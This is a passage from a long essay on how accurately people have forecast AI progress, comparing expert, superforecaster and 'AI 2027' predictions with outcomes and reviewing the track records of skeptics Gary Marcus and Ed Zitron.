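Forecasters have ways around this problem that the model leaves out. Morris mentions a harmless kind of political correctness, in which speakers choose more acceptable words and listeners still understand them. Researchers did this when they renamed their AI work "machine learning". *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that unbiased experts sometimes deliberately take an unpopular position to help their reputation. An academic might, for instance, predict AGI soon to show that she doesn't just repeat her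 colleagues' views.

### From the fringe to the Hinton Lectures

Such forecasts abruptly became respectable among the field's leading researchers. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio, who had both dismissed Legg's forecast, said they expected human-level AI within five to 20 years. In May of that year they and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement, organized by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no date, so someone could sign it without forecasting AGI soon. But the statement made the subject much harder to dismiss as the concern of cranks.

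Christiano's lectures in November 2026 show how far this change had gone. He spoke on three evenings in a Toronto theater, with a Nobel laureate as his host. The insurer Manulife was the presenting partner, and the telecommunications company TELUS sponsored an evening (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, 2026). Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation (Wells) and had earlier led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend (Gibbs, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, 2026).

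His forecast was also more definite than "a high risk" within three years. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said AI companies should stop some of their work on algorithms "right now". Such a forecast evidently hadn't kept him off the board of the foundation behind one of those companies.

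Hassabis no longer hesitates to talk about the singularity. At Stanford he said people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity", and he has publicly given AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, according to The AI Corner. He now has a Nobel Prize, so sounding strange is less likely to hurt his reputation.

It is hard to say how much of this change came from a weaker stigma and how much from better evidence. People who thought in 2015 that AGI was distant had good reasons to change their minds by 2026, even if they had never been afraid to speak. Hinton and Bengio seem to belong to this group, since, according to Legg, they thought his forecast was crazy. But their change of mind probably made it easier for less prominent people to say what they already believed.

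### Two reconsiderations

In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong in 2015. He had assumed that if AI were going to be so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock, and he took the absence of both as evidence that it would not be. He also thought of himself as a "grumpy empiricist" and disliked anything that resembled futurism. This was a reasonable way to think in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and Matthews still considers such speculation risky. But it made him rely on institutions that were no better at forecasting AI than he was, or had little reason to try.

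The people Matthews had met at the conference included Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who became responsible for Claude's personality. He now gives much more weight to the forecasts of people like them. He is still very skeptical of predictions that the economy will grow by 30% a year, but he no longer dismisses them outright. He borrows a distinction from the writer Keith Gessen, who said people might call a certain unorthodox historian crazy, but nobody would call him a fool.

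The mistake does not seem to have hurt Matthews much. His article upset many effective altruists, and their criticism made him sad, but he now works in the same community, at the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. It may have helped that he had written sympathetically about the movement's work on global health. He had also made no dated prediction that people could hold against him. His job is a reason to treat the essay with some caution, since praising people who foresaw the importance of AI is unlikely to hurt him there. But many of the events he cites are public, and he didn't have to draw attention to an eleven-year-old article.

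In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) affectionately calls people "crazy" who expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years, soon far surpass humans at almost every intellectual task, and transform the world shortly afterward. He doubts that the change will be so fast or so large, partly because extraordinary things rarely happen. But he thinks the forecast's direction survives the best objections, and that none of them is strong enough to rule out the full forecast. He therefore wants governments and other institutions to take the possibility seriously.

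Williams calls his position "responsible" skepticism. By his definition, a responsible skeptic doesn't describe today's AI as fancy autocomplete, deny what it can already do, or confidently predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall. This position counts as skeptical in 2026, though it would have been a generous view of AI's prospects in 2015.

However, "directionally correct" is an easier standard for optimists to meet. An optimist whose date was wrong by decades would still meet it by being "right but early," while a skeptic who forecast a stall in 2026 would not if progress only slowed a little. If audiences start judging forecasts by direction, they will excuse optimists' missed deadlines much more readily than skeptics' denials that AI would improve.

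### Where the stigma survives, and where it may have reversed

Many writers still treat expectations of AGI as a kind of delusion. In September 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could create superintelligent AI. He was replying to several Anthropic employees who had said the day before that AI might kill billions of people within a few years. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, compares people who expect an upheaval to the religious believers who have always thought that the world was about to end. Events could refute Newport's claim about the technology, but deBoer's comparison is harder to answer with evidence about AI because it concerns the sort of person who makes such forecasts.

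Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, likens belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory, partly because the idea is vague and its arrival date keeps moving. Legg, however, has kept to 2028 for more than two decades. The criticism of vagueness still partly applies to him. He now gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning AI that could do the intellectual tasks that most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He expects full AGI three to six years after that.

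Skepticism has remained respectable in universities too. Aaronson wrote that many of his academic colleagues were confident LLMs would soon plateau. Among colleagues like these, a junior researcher who expects AGI within five years could still face the choice Morris describes.

At an AI company, the honest skeptic may be the one who faces Morris's problem. If she sees real signs of a slowdown, she might keep quiet because her colleagues might suspect that anyone who predicts a stall dislikes the project or wants its budget for something else. Even if she spoke up and was right, some of that suspicion could remain, as it does for the adviser who correctly predicts rapid progress.

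Hiring may also keep some skeptics out. Legg said he wanted to see how comfortable applicants were with ideas far beyond the current state of the art. An open-minded skeptic could pass that test, but someone who thought AGI was nonsense might have failed it or chosen to work elsewhere. Even so, by 2023 only about 600 people, a quarter of DeepMind's staff, belonged to the AGI discussion group that Legg had started. The others may have been skeptical or just busy.

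## In which direction have recent AI forecasts been wrong?

Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how well AI would do on tests of its abilities, most of all in mathematics. They have both overestimated and underestimated its effects outside those tests. A smaller group who expected very fast progress mostly predicted advances somewhat too early.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that works with Philip Tetlock, ran a four-month forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, who had top records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world politics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

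Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on three benchmarks covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts. Across the four questions, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%.

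The four misses are closer to one large mistake about LLMs than to four separate ones, because an unexpected advance in LLMs could raise all four results at once. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, which would count heavily against both groups if the questions were independent.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what superforecasters had expected and a sixtieth of what experts had. So these forecasters did not simply underestimate all technological change.

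The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Neither group's individual forecasters beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend.

### Forecasts beside outcomes

In June 2025 the institute began monthly surveys of a new group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff at AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Members of the public and 60 superforecasters also take part, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

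Benjamin Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, and his October 2026 review compares many of its forecasts with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) adds forecasts from a later round. The forecasts in the table are group medians, except for Todd's own and the one for work tasks, for which he reports what most panelists expected.

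| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by 2030; public: 50% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Murphy and colleagues; Todd |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 | Todd |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Experts: 3.4 hours by end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
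| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% | Todd |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |

The third row measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when that round opened on April 20, 2026. On May 8, three days before the round closed, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, published a result of three hours and six minutes. So AI had already made most of the progress that panelists expected for the rest of the year.

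Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it by less. He found leaders of AI companies slightly too optimistic, but says that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. The AI Forecast Ledger marks two of these leaders' forecasts for 2025 as missed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, and OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce.

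The order of the groups can change. By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years sooner than the experts did. The public still expected this to take until 2037.

Todd's programming forecast was well above the average for all three groups but still far too low. Of the five formal forecasts he scored, three outcomes fell within his range, and the other two forecasts predicted much slower progress than occurred. He also expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it nearly reached that level in September 2026. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so a finding that almost everyone was too cautious is convenient for him. However, he counts his own errors, and most of his comparisons use other people's forecasts.

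Part of the later rise in FrontierMath scores could come from corrections to the test. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some of those errors may have made a problem impossible to get right. The corrections can't explain the 40% that AI had already scored by the end of 2025, which was above the 32% Todd expected for the end of 2026.

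### How far off was mathematics?

In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve an open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, AI produced a computer-checked proof that appears to solve the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October it had also solved hundreds of other open problems. In November it solved another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, and other people have since verified the proof, according to Williams.

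LEAP's panelists had expected a shorter wait. In August and September 2025, its experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Superforecasters and the public answered similarly. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving AI more than an 81% chance by 2040 and another quarter giving it less than 30%.

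Part of the difference from 2054 may be due to wording, since LEAP's question required only that AI help. Metaculus' stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Its median forecast was December 2035, though only 17 people contributed.

An expert who put the chance at 10% could blame bad luck if AI had solved only one Millennium problem. AI appears to have solved two in three months, and it has also solved hundreds of lesser problems, so bad luck is now a much weaker explanation. It is still possible, because the same improvement in AI probably led to most of these results, which means they aren't hundreds of independent tests of anyone's judgment.

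Ordinary mathematical work changed too. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics papers posted online that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution.

AI researchers' forecasts have not always been too cautious. The 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers about 32 specific milestones. *Through a Glass Darkly*, a review in Asterisk written after ChatGPT's release, calls those forecasts "just right". The large errors came later, so a constant tendency toward caution among AI researchers can't explain all of them.

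### The people who expected rapid progress

Todd's comparison leaves out a large group who did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who answered a survey about that year. The organizers recruited them mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were far from typical.

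Forecasters' median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine learning research. They underestimated scores on computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual), but overestimated them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later.

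Outside the tests, the forecasters' errors were larger and went in both directions. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, scored ten of her own forecasts for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). By mid-August, AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics. It had earned a perfect score at that year's Olympiad, and she thought it had essentially exceeded her harder forecast, a paper fit for a leading journal, though it might not have been able to write up the work clearly. Overall, she thought AI was passing her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But it was nowhere near organizing a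 wedding for 100 guests, which she had given a 20% chance by the end of the year, and she couldn't tell whether it could manage a child's birthday party. She warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

Some people who took rapid AI progress seriously expected too much of it by 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonably good arguments that AI would by then have a 50% chance of completing programming tasks that take a person eight hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he reported that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but that no such leap had occurred.

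### Scoring "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of very fast progress. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027, then speeds up AI research until superhuman systems arrive within the year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues described 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Both can be true when the possible dates extend many years past the most likely one. If 2027 passes without AGI, that will therefore be weaker evidence against their stated forecast than the title suggests.

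AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the pace in the group's own scenario, AI 2027. This measure compares how long AI took to reach a level with how long it took in the scenario, so a gain that took ten months instead of eight would mean 80% of the predicted pace. One shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had AI at 85% by mid-2025 and the best score was 74.5%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the overall pace had risen to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's by August 2026.

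The forecasters expected too little in one respect, which was revenue. As Todd points out, their scenario gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Their largest quantitative error was about public attention to AI, which hadn't risen at all on the survey they had chosen to track. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also concedes that China had not merged its AI projects as they had described.

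Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published their latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on November 10, 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to three times as fast would be unsurprising, and had guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

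So the forecasters best known for overestimating AI progress had just underestimated it. They had already pushed their dates later during 2025, when progress fell behind the scenario, and brought them forward in April 2026, after coding agents improved faster than they had expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By November, all of them thought AI would probably be able to replace a leading company's human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed its development.

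Being five months ahead of the "AI 2027" forecast on one measure doesn't offset slower progress on the others. The five-month estimate covers a single company and has a wide range, and the forecasters wrote their update in a hurry and are grading their own work. The fairest assessment so far is that "AI 2027" predicted progress too fast on most technical measures until the summer of 2026, but was much closer than the panels were. Its most dramatic predictions aren't due yet.

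### Test scores and daily work

Eleven days later, Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that forecasts like these still greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He used data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. The usual charts show the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. For the models in use at those companies, extrapolating from general test scores gives task lengths 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those observed at Google. The figures in "AI 2027" were more than 110 times the observed lengths at both companies.

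The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the strongest models in September 2026. Naam's ratios imply that the real figures are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He also found that the gap widened between June and October. His explanation is that test designers need tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier.

Naam responds to several of the comparison's weaknesses. Anthropic, which has published less detailed data, may be well ahead of the other two. Some requests inside a company may also be impossible for anyone. If one in ten were, an AI that succeeded at 88% of the rest would succeed at only 79% overall, and would miss the 80% mark however short the tasks were. Even so, many requests would have to be impossible to explain the gap between a day's work and 12 minutes.

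Naam's critique applies to people who treat a test result as a forecast about jobs. It does not apply to LEAP's panelists on FrontierMath, because they forecast the test score itself, and the actual score was higher than they predicted. The critique is also consistent with METR's estimate, because staff could do research much faster with an AI that fails most long assignments if they learned to give it short ones.

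Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most of those Todd reviewed, himself included, expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Murphy and colleagues described the overall effect on employment as small in late 2025, though they cited some evidence of less hiring for entry-level jobs that AI can do. However, revenue and use at work have exceeded most forecasts, and people who predicted that AI would do well on tests but find little commercial use were also wrong.

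### Did fear make forecasters guess low?

Several of these exercises kept forecasts anonymous or rewarded accuracy, and the forecasts were still too low. If forecasters had privately expected rapid AI progress but given low numbers to avoid looking gullible, their forecasts should have been higher under those conditions.

The 2022 tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organizers reported the AI results by group, so outsiders could not mock any individual for the 2.3% forecast. But participants had an audience in one another. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they deliberated in four stages and earned credit for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. A superforecaster might have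 kept their number low for fear of looking silly to the rest of the group, even though a higher one would have scored better.

Entrants in the Metaculus tournament also underestimated benchmark performance, even though they were competing for prize money. Open Philanthropy published its analysis partly because money should make people more careful. The entrants overestimated computing power, the volume of AI research and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, so a general fear of sounding excited about AI doesn't easily explain their errors.

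LEAP and the AI Impacts survey are better for testing how privacy affects forecasts than how rewards do. Both report medians for large groups, so an economist on LEAP could enter a very high number without her colleagues seeing it in the results. Todd, by contrast, chose to publish his forecasts. The 2025 survey gave less privacy, at least to those who did well, since Epoch AI named Cotra and another high scorer. Its forecasters were still the most accurate about benchmarks, probably because the people who signed up already expected rapid progress.

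Fear for their reputations therefore can't be the main reason these forecasters guessed too low. Todd explains his own errors differently. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated gains on a test as if they would add up when they were closer to multiplying, which is an easy mistake to make even when no one else will see the forecast. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 12% two years later, while doubling every six months gives 64%.

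Reputation could still have an indirect effect. Forecasters base some of their beliefs on what experts say in public, and if those experts had been shading their views, a sincere panelist would have absorbed the bias without feeling any pressure herself. Ana's prediction of a stall, and the others that followed her lead, would look just as convincing to someone filling in an anonymous form.

The panels also show how someone could sincerely predict a stall. In 2025 LEAP's experts gave an average 28% chance that by 2030 progress would have leveled off near that year's abilities, and a 23% chance that it would have been rapid, with the rest on something in between. Forced to choose between a plateau and rapid progress, the average panelist would sincerely have chosen a plateau, even with equal penalties for both mistakes. Advances since then have all but ruled out a plateau at the 2025 level.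 But 28% is far from the certainty implied by "pure fantasy", so the panel's private doubts don't explain the confidence of the loudest skeptics.

Reputational pressure can more easily affect whether people publish a forecast than what they answer in a survey. Cotra recalls that several people whose views she respects thought her forecasts for 2026 were probably somewhat too bullish. When Todd published his article on AGI in March 2025, many readers accused him of falling for company hype, though most of its numbers for 2026 turned out to be on track or too low. He could have given the same numbers in a survey without drawing that criticism.

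## How have prominent deep learning skeptics fared since large language models?

Gary Marcus and Ed Zitron are probably the best-known people to have predicted that LLM progress would stall, and both have kept their public platforms despite failed predictions. Neither had a job he could easily lose, since Marcus had already retired from New York University and Zitron owns his public relations firm. Any penalty would have to come from readers, peers, or people who invite them to speak.

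### Marcus and the wall

In March 2022 Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that making neural networks bigger would not give them real understanding, and that AI needed to combine neural networks with older symbolic methods. Despite the title, he wrote only that deep learning might already be running into limits. The next month OpenAI announced a much better image generator, and Sam Altman wished on Twitter for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". OpenAI released GPT-4 less than a year later.

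The title of Gary Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" was wrong if read as a forecast that deep learning would stop improving. Marcus also expected that bigger models would continue to produce made-up claims, and that has held up much better.

In May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, Marcus testified to a US Senate subcommittee, seated beside Altman. The senators wanted to hear about risks and regulation, so the invitation wasn't a judgment of his forecasting, but his claim that deep learning was "hitting a wall" evidently hadn't disqualified him. Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, later interviewed him as "one of the best-known skeptics" of generative AI (Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*), and the physicist Brian Greene hosted him for a public conversation (World Science Festival, *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*). Talking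 Points Memo, a political site, recommended him to its readers as "highly respected" (*More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*).

After researchers at Apple published a paper on the limits of AI reasoning in 2025, the investor Josh Wolfe wrote that they had "GaryMarcus'd" AI reasoning, meaning that they had exposed it as overhyped. Marcus took this as a compliment in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*.

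### Counting his predictions

Marcus grades his own predictions. He gave himself seven out of seven for 2024 and asked Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, for a critique. Habryka compared each prediction with its opposite, judged which looked truer in hindsight, and gave Marcus 3.25 out of seven.

Most of the gap came from vague wording. Marcus had predicted "no massive advance", which he said would show in either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 that year, so he scored the prediction as correct. Habryka scored it as wrong because 2024 brought reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Marcus had also predicted "modest lasting corporate adoption". Habryka saw companies rushing to use AI, but Marcus objected that trying a product is not adopting it. He called the critique uncharitable, and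 some readers agreed with him. I suspect nobody could settle such a dispute from the original seven phrases.

Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He wrote that AGI had not arrived, GPT-5 was underwhelming, models still hallucinated (presented false statements as fact) and agents were unreliable. Much of this is true, but it is consistent with both a stall and rapid progress. "AI 2027" didn't forecast AGI for 2025 either. Someone could have made 16 correct predictions and still been badly surprised by how fast AI companies' revenue grew that year.

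In March 2026, davegoldblatt published a much larger tally, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, which extracted 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. Claude scored each claim against the evidence as of March 2. ChatGPT made a separate, more cautious assessment by sorting the claims into 164 themes and comparing them with AI companies' documentation. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and he did best on claims about specific technical faults.

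No person checked the verdicts. In a discussion on frontpage, davegoldblatt said that the two analyses agreed on clusters such as security weaknesses but differed on harder cases. He said the Claude analysis had no published table of evidence, and admitted that he had no clean answer to the objection that an LLM was judging claims about LLMs.

I think the bigger weakness is that every claim counts equally, even when it repeats an earlier one. If a columnist writes nine times that chatbots make things up and once, falsely, that they have stopped improving, he scores 90%, though a reader who acted on the false claim would have made a serious mistake. One commenter on frontpage suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true claim would count for less when Marcus used it to support a false one. Another thought his accuracy had improved because he now criticized LLMs mainly where most people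 agreed with him, and kept his grander claims unfalsifiable. The dataset can't rule that out, but it does show that a regular reader of his newsletter would have learned many true things about what AI gets wrong, which is one reason to keep reading it.

The tally also stopped before the wave of results in mathematics.

### "Pure fantasy" and the Riemann hypothesis

Marcus's clearest failed call is his July 2025 dismissal of Eric Schmidt's mathematics forecast as "pure fantasy". He was much less certain in October 2026, when OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that the company had disclosed almost nothing about its method or failure rate. He thought the system might be a legitimate step toward AGI, or might be a clever use of proof-checking software "with no generality whatsoever".

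On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were drawing the wrong lessons. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have done it alone. The work also depended on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing for it. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing similar. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which was astonishing but led to little else.

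Marcus also described the proof as 250,000 pages long. The day after his post, Alpöge admitted that this figure was a joke and that the proof was about 60,000 pages long (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Marcus could not have known that, and a 60,000-page proof is not elegant either. The organizations behind Lean and its library had already confirmed that the proof was correct.

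Marcus reminded readers that he had predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. He seems to have been right, but the prediction fits poorly with his verdict on Schmidt, which he doesn't mention in the post. Anyone who expected checkable methods to do especially well in mathematics had a reason to think that great advances there were possible.

He was surprised, as were many others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035.

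### Are reliability, profit and generality the real tests?

Marcus now argues that AI still isn't trustworthy enough for many uses, that it isn't profitable enough to justify the investment, and that no one has shown that its success in mathematics carries over elsewhere.

Marcus's case is strongest on reliability. Ramez Naam found that AI manages much shorter tasks at work than its test scores suggest, as Marcus would expect. On profit, the companies have promised to spend far more than they earn, though their revenue has also grown faster than most forecasters expected.

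Generality is the hardest of the three to judge. Computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, so rapid progress in those fields is compatible with Marcus's view. Yudkowsky accepts nearly the same premise but draws a frightening conclusion. He expects the methods to generalize to "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making AI better at making AI. On that view, AI could stay poor at negotiating contracts and still change the world very quickly. The two men disagree more about how much of what matters is testable than about what happened in November.

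Marcus has also set ten challenges for AI to meet by the end of 2027. In September 2026, he put the number solved at approximately zero in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. Some, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, leave a lot of room for argument. Another asks AI to turn arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check, with little or no human help. The Riemann proof is similar, but it wouldn't count because of Alpöge's guidance.

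These tests are fair, and Marcus was already complaining about unreliability in 2022, so he didn't invent them after losing an argument. But his forecast about mathematics was still wrong.

### Zitron's deadlines

Zitron's calls were mostly bolder than Marcus's. In March 2024 he asked in his newsletter whether AI had peaked. That summer he wrote that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked", according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*. A forum user, simianwords, has collected other calls he made in 2024, including a claim that the technology was reaching the limits of what it could do and how accurate it could be.

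Dan Luu reviewed Ed Zitron's AI predictions after seeing a Reddit post that mocked them. Luu suspected that the poster might have picked the silliest ones, so he asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions without favoring right or wrong ones. He then read or skimmed the linked posts and dropped any unfalsifiable predictions. Where he disagreed with ChatGPT's reading, that reading was usually unfair to Zitron. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces some of the entries.

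| Zitron's prediction | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026 | Luu |
| Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot by the end of the year is absurd | Gemini reached 750 million | Luu |
| Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion | It sold for $60 billion | Tsai |
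| The AI bubble will pop "no later than Q2 2026" | AI shares fell sharply that autumn | Tsai |

Luu judged Zitron "wrong on roughly everything" up to November 2025. Most of Zitron's later predictions were either not yet due or impossible to test. Zitron had also been extremely confident, writing that someone at Google should have been fired over the Gemini figure, and that it should be the chief executive. Luu points out that a forecaster that certain should almost never be wrong.

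Luu clearly despises Zitron's work, and he expects his own review to contain errors. He had already corrected one entry after a reader pointed out that Zitron was probably talking about a different model. The list also isn't a random sample, since ChatGPT may find famous predictions more easily than dull ones. But readers can check facts such as Meta's revenue and the price of Cursor without relying on Luu.

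Zitron has become less specific rather than more cautious. In *AI Bubble 2027*, he called the "AI 2027" forecasters cowards who "can't even commit to a prediction". He has also written that it isn't "super useful to attach things to time", and Luu noticed that Zitron's dated predictions became rarer afterward. If this was a response to being wrong, the penalty led him to make claims that are harder to prove wrong.

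Ed Zitron kept denying that models had improved. In January 2026 he said they were basically the same as a year earlier. He conceded in an IT Brew interview, *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, that they might be better at coding. On June 8 he published the newsletter *AI Is Slowing Down*. A month earlier, METR's tests had shown AI completing software tasks twice as long as in April's figures.

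### What failure has cost Zitron

By late 2025 Zitron's newsletter had more than 80,000 subscribers, and his podcast had reached Spotify's top 20 among technology shows, according to a Wired profile by Tommy Craggs that Tsai quotes. He also had a book on the way, and public radio and Slate's technology podcast had him on to discuss the bubble. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, interviewed him on its own podcast and credited him with being among the first to call AI a bubble (Bateman and Zitron, 2025, in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*), although by then he had been announcing the bubble's end for well over a year.

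He told Craggs that his public relations firm hadn't lost any business over his attacks on the AI industry. The firm's work includes seeking publicity for AI companies, according to the excerpt in Longreads (2025).

Zitron's standing is much lower among people who check figures for a living or a hobby. The journalist Timothy B. Lee looked at a spreadsheet that Zitron had used to estimate Anthropic's revenue and found that it counted ten days of March twice and left out others. According to The Argument, Zitron mostly argued in 2024 that companies weren't using AI and that it would not improve enough to change that, but as both claims became harder to defend, he increasingly accused AI companies of lying about their revenue.

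Nick Heer describes in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* how Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his wrong predictions. Zitron replied that he had learned a lot in two years, and the interview moved on. In a Reddit comment that Luu quotes, he suggested that he faces hostility because some men dislike his emotional honesty and people who don't do thorough work resent his. More recently, in *Premium: Bursting Bubbles*, Zitron (2026) complained that anyone who calls a bubble early is told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong".

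### Which warnings did the fall in AI shares support?

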